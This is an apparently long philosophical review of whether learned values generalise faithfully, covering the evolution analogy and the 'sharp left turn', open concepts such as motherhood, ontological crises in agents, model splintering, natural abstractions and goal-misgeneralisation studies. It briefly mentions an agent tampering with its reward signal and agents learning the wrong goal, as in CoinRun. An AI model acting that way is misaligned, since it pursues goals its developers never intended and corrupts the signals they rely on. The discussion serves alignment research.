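The question of faithful generalisation became prominent in debates about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the values we intend. Developers train a system in some circumstances and use it in others, so they need to know whether the goals it learned will carry over. Several writers have treated natural selection as a precedent, because for a long time it was the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and because it shaped human desires in an environment very different from the one humans now live in.

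The best-known version of the argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly success in passing on copies of one's genes, either through one's own children or by helping relatives. But it produced people who want things like sex and food rather than fitness itself, and contraception lets them have sex without having children. Yudkowsky infers that even very thorough training towards a goal need not give a system that goal.

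He also explains why abilities might carry over when goals do not. Experience tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a desire that matched the intended goal only in the old circumstances. So humans could learn to land on the Moon while no longer doing what had once spread their genes. His colleague Nate Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour does not carry over.

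Contraception shows the difference between two easily confused kinds of fidelity, one to ancestral values and the other to the effect that made those values spread. A woman who takes the pill may want what her ancestors wanted, including sex, affection and, at some times, not to be pregnant. If so, she has kept their values and departed only from that effect. The argument in *AGI Ruin* is about the effect, which makes sense for its purpose, because developers care about what a system will do and not about whether it keeps its original values. But the argument does not show that human values have changed.

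Kaj Sotala replied that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target of selection. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour by letting all the light ones breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. With his figures, the gene for lightness multiplies 45 times in a generation and the gene for darkness 32.5 times. Those numbers are the genes' fitnesses, but he is selecting for light colour, not fitness. In nature, the favoured trait can change, as it did when soot made dark moths fitter in English cities and cleaner air later made light ones fitter again.

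Sotala thinks selection gave humans many separate desires, including one to look after children, and that most people still act on them. Foragers also kept their families small by infanticide or neglect long before modern contraception, so limiting family size is not new. As one of his readers objected, the comparison with infanticide is weak because by then the mother has already gone through the burden and danger of pregnancy.

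Sotala is right that no moth or human was ever trying to be fit. But nature, unlike his breeder, has no preference. To explain why dark moths replaced light ones near factories, we have to say that birds ate fewer of the dark ones, which therefore left more offspring. The description in terms of reproduction thus explains something that "selection for darkness" does not. Both descriptions fit the same history, as several descriptions of the frog's prey did, so we cannot say that humans missed evolution's target until somebody specifies which description counts.

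Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the analogy between evolution and AI training. When a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned during their lives is lost, and selection has only slightly changed the balance of traits in the next generation. AI training adjusts the system that does the learning, so he thinks it is more like one person's learning than like evolution. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he rejects both treating the human sharp left turn as evidence that AI will have one and trying to salvage evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

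He has also argued that selection could never have made our ancestors want fitness, because none of them had the idea of it, and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. If no ancestor valued fitness, modern people cannot have failed to carry that value forward.

### Would the designer be pleased?

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much in detail, and offers a story instead. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago so that each will pass on their genes about as well as possible. She gives them pain so that they avoid injury, and a taste for sugar so that they eat well. She tests the design in Africa, leaves, and comes back in 2025. She finds ice cream, video games and birth control, and people who take a drug because they dislike the appetite she gave them.

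It is hard to say whether Ev should be pleased. Some writers think she should, because humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes asks what she would think if people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule, XNA, that never led to cancer. This would be a disaster if she had wanted them to spread DNA, but harmless or even welcome if any nucleic acid would do. He calls such questions "very stupid", because Ev is fictional and many different goals would have led her to the same design.

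This comes close to the no-fact argument. A real designer might also have no answer if, like Hart's legislators, she had never had to consider the choice. But Byrnes's practical worry about AI does not depend on there being a fact about whether humans were faithful to evolution. Ev is surprised, and future programmers may be surprised by the goals their systems develop. Such a surprise can be very unpleasant even if the original instructions did not rule it out.

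In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight warns against choosing the target after seeing the result. For example, concluding that it must be easy to make people want to watch short videos, because modern people spend a lot of time watching them on their phones, "paints the target around the arrow". To avoid this, dynomight considers only goals that plausibly helped our ancestors to reproduce. He takes seven from a psychological model published in 2010 and scores each out of 10 for how strongly people still pursue it.

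| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Food, air, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Avoiding violence and accidents | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average is 8.2, but the blogger admits to having made the numbers up.

People pursue most of the things that helped their ancestors reproduce, but they do not try to reproduce as much as possible. One could conclude that evolution failed badly, because people ignore the best way of spreading their genes. A Dutch sperm donor may have 1,000 biological children, yet hardly anyone tries to copy him. One could also conclude that evolution succeeded remarkably well, because people who could easily avoid having children go through years of fertility treatment to have them. As with William James's question about the hunter and the squirrel, the answer depends on what we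 mean, in this case by "succeed".

The warning about targets applies to moral concepts too. Someone who approves of how courts now treat intended parents may say that motherhood was always about care. To show this, she needs evidence from before the new cases arose, and some of that evidence is against her. England had no legal adoption until 1926, so until then a woman could bring up a child from infancy without the law recognising her as its mother.

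### Four standards

People who say that a value generalised faithfully may be applying any of four standards. The *extension* standard requires the concept to still apply to what it determinately applied to before, and to still exclude what it excluded. The *function* standard requires the concept to still have the effect for which it was selected or kept in use. The *cues* standard requires people to still respond to the same observable features. The *endorsement* standard requires that people would have approved each change, on reflection, when it came.

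The standards give the same results in ordinary cases. For example, a woman who conceives, bears and brings up a child is its mother under all of them. They give different results for contraception, egg donation and unrelated children who grow up together.

| What people do | Extension | Function | Cues | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want sex while using contraception | Faithful | Unfaithful if the function is reproduction | Faithful | Faithful for most users, though the Catholic Church objects |
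| Count the woman who bears a child from a donated egg as its mother | Neither | Faithful if the function is to give a child someone to care for it; unfaithful if it is to direct care to genetic offspring | Faithful | May depend on which cases people met first |
| Feel a sibling's aversion to an unrelated child they grew up with | Unfaithful if siblings must share a parent | Unfaithful if the function is to prevent inbreeding | Faithful | Unclear, because nobody chose it |

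Contraception is the standard example in the AI debate, but it is hardly an open case for sexual desire. Our ancestors already had sex that could not lead to a child, during pregnancy and after the menopause, so contraceptive sex was among the things they wanted. It looks like a failure only when judged by the desire's evolutionary function, and not always then. A mother who delays her second pregnancy to keep her first child alive may end up with more surviving descendants.

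For egg donation, the standard of extension gives no verdict if "mother" was open. The standard of function gives conflicting verdicts, because the evolved attachment and the inherited word may have different functions. The old cues, pregnancy and possibly nursing, point to the woman who gives birth. If Westermarck was right that children who grow up together develop a sexual aversion to each other, that aversion follows the old cues exactly, even when most societies would not have classed the children as siblings. The villagers on Langkawi, who think that sharing food makes people kin, might judge that case differently.

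All three count as faithful by the standard of cues, which suggests that the standard is too easy to meet. Some birds will leave their own eggs to sit on a larger, painted dummy egg. They respond to the same features their ancestors did, but it would be strange to say that they had faithfully extended their care for their young to painted wood. The standard of function explains what has gone wrong with the birds, but it can count a person as unfaithful to something she and her ancestors never cared about.

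The endorsement standard does not depend on earlier content in the same way. Byrnes describes something like it as a "cop-out" for AI. If we cannot predict what a system will come to want, we could give it social and moral drives we approve of and accept whatever it wants after learning and reflecting. He points out that we already treat the next generation this way, leaving the future to people whose choices we cannot foresee.

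A series of steps that people endorse can end by reversing the verdict on a clear case. Medieval church law forbade lenders to charge interest. Theologians came to allow compensation for late repayment, then for profit the lender had given up by making the loan, and eventually the Church accepted ordinary loans at moderate interest. Many of the people who took these steps thought they were applying the old rule. The result may be an improvement, but it is a revision, and a theologian who opposed all interest in 1200 would not have recognised it as his own view. People's endorsement of a change is therefore a test of whether it was legitimate, not of whether it was faithful to the original value.

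The no-fact argument works best against claims about extension. It applies to claims about function only where a concept had several functions that now conflict. It applies to claims about cues only where some of the old cues are present and others are missing. It does not apply to claims about endorsement, because people can approve or reject a change even when the old concept did not require any particular answer.

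### A worked model

Even for extension, the argument proves less than it seems to. The following illustrative model, which uses made-up numbers, applies the old concept of a mother to ten women.

The concept determinately applies to four of them, who each conceived and bore a child. One is bringing up her baby, one never wanted hers, one leaves hers with a nanny all week, and one has a grown-up son who lives abroad. It determinately does not apply to the midwife, to the neighbour who babysits or to the baby's elder sister. The other three women are open cases:

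- *B* gave birth to a child from a donated egg.
- *D* donated that egg.
- *S* supplied an egg that a surrogate carried for her.

Each way of answering yes or no for all ten women is a possible extension of the concept, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible extensions. An extension here counts as faithful if it agrees with the old concept in all seven determinate cases. It may go either way in the three open ones, so 2³ = 8 extensions are faithful. The other 1,016 each reverse at least one determinate case, so they are determinately unfaithful.

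In this model, there is always a fact about whether a later society has been faithful overall, even though three of the ten cases are open. The no-fact argument is about single cases, so it does not show that there is no fact about the society's use of the concept as a whole. In a stricter sense of "faithful", an extension would count only if the old concept required it. No extension is faithful in that sense, because the old concept did not require any particular one of the eight.

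So far the open cases are independent of one another, but the old concept may also have contained principles that connect them. Suppose it implied that every child has exactly one mother. Then exactly one of *B* and *D* is the mother of the child from the donated egg. Suppose it also implied that we must treat women in the same biological position alike. *D* and *S* each supplied an egg that another woman carried, so either both are mothers or neither is.

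| *B* | *D* | *S* | Exactly one of *B* and *D* | *D* and *S* alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fails | Fails |
| Yes | No | Yes | Passes | Fails |
| Yes | No | No | Passes | Passes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| No | Yes | No | Passes | Fails |
| No | No | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| No | No | No | Fails | Passes |

The first tie reduces the eight faithful extensions to four, and the second reduces them to two. One remaining extension defines the mother by birth, and the other by genes. All three women are still open cases, because each is a mother on one extension and not on the other. But a court that said yes to both *B* and *D* would now be unfaithful, although neither answer is unfaithful by itself. The fourth step of the argument is true of each woman considered alone, but that does not make every combination of answers faithful.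 Shapiro's speakers faced the same kind of constraint when they sorted cards from green to yellow.

The third row of the table shows the most common practice today, which is based on who intended to raise the child. It fails the second tie, so whether it is faithful depends on whether the old concept required people to treat *D* and *S* alike.

There is some reason to think it did, since a woman who never wanted her baby was still its mother, but she was both its birth mother and its genetic mother. California's retreat from its one-mother rule suggests that the first tie is equally doubtful. If it is open whether the old concept contained a tie, it is also open how many of the eight extensions are faithful.

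The model also treats the list of cases as complete, which Waismann thought it could never be. Adding a woman who donated only the mitochondria would double the number of faithful extensions to sixteen if her case is also open. The proportions mean very little anyway, because nobody chooses among 1,024 extensions at random.

The model also doesn't show whether people have been faithful. Psychologists who began to count a single unkind remark as bullying were unfaithful to the 1970s definition, even if their definition is better.

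### Values that evolution may discredit

Being faithful to an old value is not always good, because the value may have been mistaken. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origin of a value to cast doubt on it. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. If you believed that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then found out that somebody had given you a pill designed to make you believe this, your belief might still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you would have lost your justification for it. Debunking arguments hold that natural selection is like the pill, because it gave us values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

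Philosophers have used *local* debunking arguments against particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species. *Global* ones challenge a whole domain, such as all of morality. Sharon Street argues that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors have more children, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to them. Dale and Saad regard the global arguments as the greater threat but probably the less plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. They also stress that debunking arguments are very controversial, though even an unsound one could change what people or AI systems value.

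A local debunking argument does not settle who the mother is in cases of egg donation. If we favour genetic relatives only because this spread our ancestors' genes, perhaps genes should not determine motherhood. But selection also shaped the attachment that comes with pregnancy and nursing, so the same argument counts against the birth mother's claim. And if the old concept left the case open, it implied no answer to debunk. The argument could weaken our confidence in an inclination without showing what the concept had required.

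Dale and Saad doubt that our values are safe from these arguments even if moral facts depend on our own attitudes, in which case selection could not have led us away from moral truths that exist independently of us. On one such view, the moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to waste food might drop that belief after learning where it came from, and the belief would then have been mistaken on this view. The standard of endorsement has the same complication, because people may approve a change only while they do not know why it appeals to them.

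Dale and Saad's example of digital minds bears on copies like Clara's. Suppose humans are biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible in the ancestral environment. That origin would undermine the bias as a reason for ignoring what digital minds want. They offer this as a hypothetical and do not claim to have found such a bias. Even if they are right, it would show only that the copy's interests matter, not that the copy is Clara.

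A capable AI system may come across debunking arguments by itself. Developers could train it to accept the good ones, but Dale and Saad think the "open texture" of the range of possible arguments prevents training on all of them. The system might learn to reject favouritism towards one's own species because it comes from tribal instincts, and then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad would rather a system changed its values too little than too much, as long as people could still correct it, because a powerful system that wrongly gave up a good value might do irreversible damage. However, this caution could also preserve bad values, such as those of a system built in a society that practised slavery.

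## What happens to an artificial agent's goals when its picture of the world changes?

A change in an agent's model of the world can make its goal unclear, even if nobody has argued it out of its values. Suppose engineers build an agent that knows classical physics and tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which in its model depends on how atoms move. They then replace its model with a quantum one in which atoms are no longer basic and may not appear at all. The agent now has no obvious way to tell which states of the new model satisfy its goal. Such a change in the kinds of thing an agent takes the world to contain is called an *ontology shift*.

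The example comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which calls the agent's predicament an *ontological crisis*. Engineers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because we care about what the agent does to the world, and an agent whose goal depends on a signal may tamper with that signal.

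### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent makes an observation that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's goal is a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every state of the old model *O*₀.

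To carry the goal over to the new model *O*₁, de Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. He also looks for a function φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse.

He chooses the pair that makes the models match as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P*‖*Q*), which is zero when *Q* matches *P* and grows as *Q* gives less probability to what *P* says will happen. On his description, φ and φ⁻¹ should minimise

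Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

(His printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which seems to be a slip.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random values and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave the translation in the table. The last column applies the same translation to a goal he did not consider, staying in the left half of the corridor.

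| New cell | Old counterpart | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the left half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the agent's old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" referred to the same cell, as "birth mother" and "genetic mother" once referred to the same woman. The corridor is actually longer than in that model, so the two descriptions now refer to different cells. The agent goes to the right end, as most of us would expect, though de Blanc admits that, at a stretch, it could instead stand one step short of it.

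The agent chooses between these two readings by minimising a quantity that does not include *U*, so the old goal has no influence on how the agent translates it. The agent would expect to see an end wall in old cell 4 but does not see one in new cell 4, so identifying the two would make the third term infinite. De Blanc chose to give weight to what the agent sees. This is sensible, but if the programmers had wanted the robot three steps from the left end because there was a socket there, the procedure would still send it to the wall.

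De Blanc says that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the two ends, but a robot in new cell 3 returns to cell 3 with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to return to cell 2 or to cell 4. The old model had no middle cell, so the translation has to divide it between its neighbours. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

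### Do people face the same problem?

Wei Dai argued in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that humans, like artificial agents, can face ontological crises, in which their goals refer to things that are missing from their new model of the world. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal refers to coins, which the new model does not list.

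In Dai's view, our everyday model divides the world into oneself, other people and dumb matter, and treats pain as a label attached to a person. Physics has no such labels, and we have little idea how to restate our values in its terms, so we keep the everyday model and consult physics when we need a better prediction. Dai calls this rather clever but doubts it will still work if people can make countless copies of themselves or merge into group minds. He also suggests that there may be no acceptable way to translate our values into the terms of physics, because many of us want a translation that isn't arbitrary, and evolution assembled our everyday models haphazardly.

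One commenter replied that learning that apples are made of atoms does not make them harder to eat. That seems right, and another commenter's remark helps explain why. Our concepts are already connected to the world by the process that produces our everyday picture of it. When we see an apple, light from it leads us to apply the concept, and a new theory of what fruit is made of does not change that. The robot could likewise have kept its old coin detector and used the new physics alongside it.

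The reply does not help with copies, though. A third commenter asks how to weigh everyone's views equally once minds can be uploaded. If Clara makes a thousand copies of herself before an election, we have to decide whether she gets one vote or 1,001, and we can't settle that by knowing exactly what the copies are made of.

### Two failures

The apples and the copies illustrate different problems that an agent can face after an ontology shift. It may be unable to find its old concept in the new model, or it may find several equally good successors.

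The change-collecting robot has the first problem. The coins are still coins and still on the floor, but the robot cannot identify them. The problem is worse if nothing in the world fits the concept. The wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example of an ontological crisis. Dai doubts that it is much of one, since a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from the same world without the gods. A woman who wanted above all to please God has lost her purpose, but her concept is not open, because it determinately applies to nothing if there is no God.

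Only the second problem is a case of open texture. If Newton had told a machine to track a body's mass, it would have faced this problem when it learned relativity. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, criticizes discussions of the subject for usually choosing examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want. Such examples mostly test whether an agent can find the old concept again.

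### How often will there be several successors?

Two proposals from the early 2020s lead us to expect different answers. Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded the company Aligned AI, thinks the problem is everywhere and calls it *model splintering*. In one of his examples, a robot sorts red objects from blue ones. All the red ones so far have been smooth cubes that do not glow in the dark, and all the blue ones have been furry eggs that do. The robot gets a point for every red object. Once its model includes all four features, any reward of the form

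*R* = α(red) + β(cube) + γ(smooth) + δ(dark), where α + β + γ + δ = 1,

gives the same score as the old one for every object it has met. Then a furry red cube comes along that does not glow. Counting red objects gives it one point, counting smooth objects gives it none, and weighting the four features equally gives it three-quarters of a point. These rewards stand to the old one as admissible sharpenings stand to a concept.

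Armstrong noticed that a reward that counts every red object *except the new one* also fits the past perfectly, so by this test any new object would splinter any goal. To avoid this, he considers only "natural" versions of the reward, roughly the simple ones. His theory needs naturalness to exclude silly candidates, much as reference magnetism does.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth puts more trust in naturalness. To predict how a gas will affect something far away, we need only a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure, not the position of each molecule. According to the hypothesis, most systems have short summaries of this kind, the summaries are the concepts people already use, and many different kinds of mind would arrive at them. Wentworth expects natural concepts to be discrete, so that a mind may have the concept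 of a tree or lack it, but no natural concept is almost the same as *tree*. If so, an old concept will usually have one natural successor. In a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he puts the probability that the things humans care about are natural abstractions at 85 per cent or more, but is less certain about human values themselves.

A reader of Wentworth's proposal raised the example of land ownership. Under American law, landowners used to control everything above their land, to an indefinite height, but lawmakers changed this after the invention of the aeroplane. Wentworth answered that people are bad at defining their natural concepts and have to correct the definitions when new situations come up. On his view, open texture belongs to our definitions, not to the concepts behind them. This is plausible for trees, but it is harder to believe that a natural concept of ownership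 had already settled how high a farmer's control reached before aeroplanes existed.

### What researchers have found since 2025

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure of translating a concept into another's terms. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a concept that accounts for every connection between the parts. Alice's concept Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

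- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough by itself to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions, because we can measure it in any large enough chunk, and distant chunks have little else in common. Alice can guarantee that Bob's concept determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent. She needs redundancy because Bob's concept might be a complete description of *X*₁, or of *X*₂, so she must be able to recover hers from either. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist.

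We can apply the theorem to motherhood. Let *X*₁ be what a midwife sees at a birth and *X*₂ the result of a genetic test, and assume they share no information except the mother's identity. Before egg donation, both identified the same woman. Suppose that one birth in a thousand now involves a donated egg. Each identification still predicts the other to within a few hundredths of a bit on average. The theorem allows for small errors, so "birth mother" and "genetic mother" are both approximately natural latents and nearly determine each other across all births. But in the donated-egg births, which are the ones that go to court, the two methods identify different women, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

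Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that neural networks tend to arrive at common internal representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow because they are converging on a shared model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size distorts the usual measures of similarity. Scores can rise with width even when networks are unrelated, and they can also rise with depth because there are more layers to compare and researchers often report only the best match.

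To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the two networks' items no longer matched, and measured how much similarity appeared by chance. After the correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items nearest to each other, but not at the same distances. The neighbour measure is also much less prone to the distortion, because with 1,001 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would share only about 1 per cent of neighbours.

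Other researchers disagree about how much of the hypothesis survives. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what networks converge to. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the original hypothesis posits a much stronger kind of agreement than the overlap between neighbours offered as evidence for it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, against 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' shared design rather than from what they have learned about the world.

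Even perfect convergence would not show what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. This is the same problem as with the frog's signal. These studies also do not test cases where features that usually occur together are separated. Two networks could both place mothers near daughters and midwives, and still classify an egg donor differently.

Work on training has a similar gap. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent may learn to go right and ignore the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claimed in *CoinRun* to have solved this problem without giving the agent any new reward information. Fortune (2023) reported that their agent needed 50 examples with the coin in other places. The result is useful, but the designers had wanted the coin all along, so the agent only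 had to recover an existing answer.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if the training environment fits two goals that later diverge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a remedy that concentrates training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. The paper assumes that a reliable signal shows which goal is the true one when the two diverge. It leaves to future work cases where the true goal is itself underspecified, as with open concepts.

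### What should the agent do?

An agent with several successor concepts could keep all of them under consideration, act cautiously or ask people. De Blanc's corridor shows how the first two differ. Suppose the goal is to stay in the left half, which is worth 1, and new cell 3 contains a charger worth another 0.6.

| How the agent treats cell 3 | Value of cell 3 | Value of cell 2 | Where it goes |
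|---|---|---|---|
| As part of the left half | 1.6 | 1 | Cell 3 |
| As outside the left half | 0.6 | 1 | Cell 2 |
| By de Blanc's average | 1.103 | 1 | Cell 3 |
| By the least favourable reading | 0.6 | 1 | Cell 2 |

Averaging is easier to defend if the agent suspects the question has a hidden answer. If the question is open, the agent should follow J. Robert G. Williams's advice to Clara and settle on one reading.

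An agent can sometimes satisfy every reading of its goal without averaging them. Suppose a hospital tells its software to phone a child's mother in an emergency, and one woman provided the egg while another gave birth. The software can phone both. Auerbach and Elyashiv's ruling of doubt works the same way. But if the software needs the mother's consent to an operation and the two women disagree, no action satisfies both readings.

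Armstrong recommends more caution the more a goal has splintered. This works well when one option is acceptable on every reading of the goal, as cell 2 is. Otherwise, caution can rule out valuable options. A cautious system told never to take organs from the living would refuse every brain-dead donor.

Asking people is the obvious remedy when they know what they want but have not fully said it. Armstrong distinguishes this from the case where their preferences are themselves underdefined, and says asking for feedback is not enough there. The agent can ask its programmer whether the middle cell belongs to the left half, but she may never have considered a corridor with a middle cell. Her answer would then be a new decision, like that of Hart's legislators, rather than a report of a preference she already had.

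Companies already rely on such decisions. They train language models on written principles, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that where these are underspecified, annotators and training algorithms have to arbitrate, which gives them considerable discretion. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, and the answers diverged substantially in over 70,000. Three models then judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the wording differently. However, many of the requests involved conflicts between clear values, such as one for a paragraph promising a company's board a 50 per cent saving with no caveats.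 The figures therefore do not measure how often the concepts themselves were open.

People may also give an AI system a concept that does not suit it. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, worries that AI systems will adopt a human sense of self because we model them on ourselves, although they have no need to identify with a single instance. If we tell a system that its copies are different individuals, it may start to treat them that way.

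A system that asks for guidance should therefore keep track of whether people are reporting what they already meant by a concept or deciding how to extend it. It could check whether their answers depend on which cases they consider first. If they do, the system can still follow the answer, as we follow a statute, but it should be slow to generalise from it. Suppose a court gives a surrogate's baby to the genetic mother. If the system concludes that genes are what people have always meant by motherhood, it may tell a woman who bore a child from a donated egg that she is not the mother.
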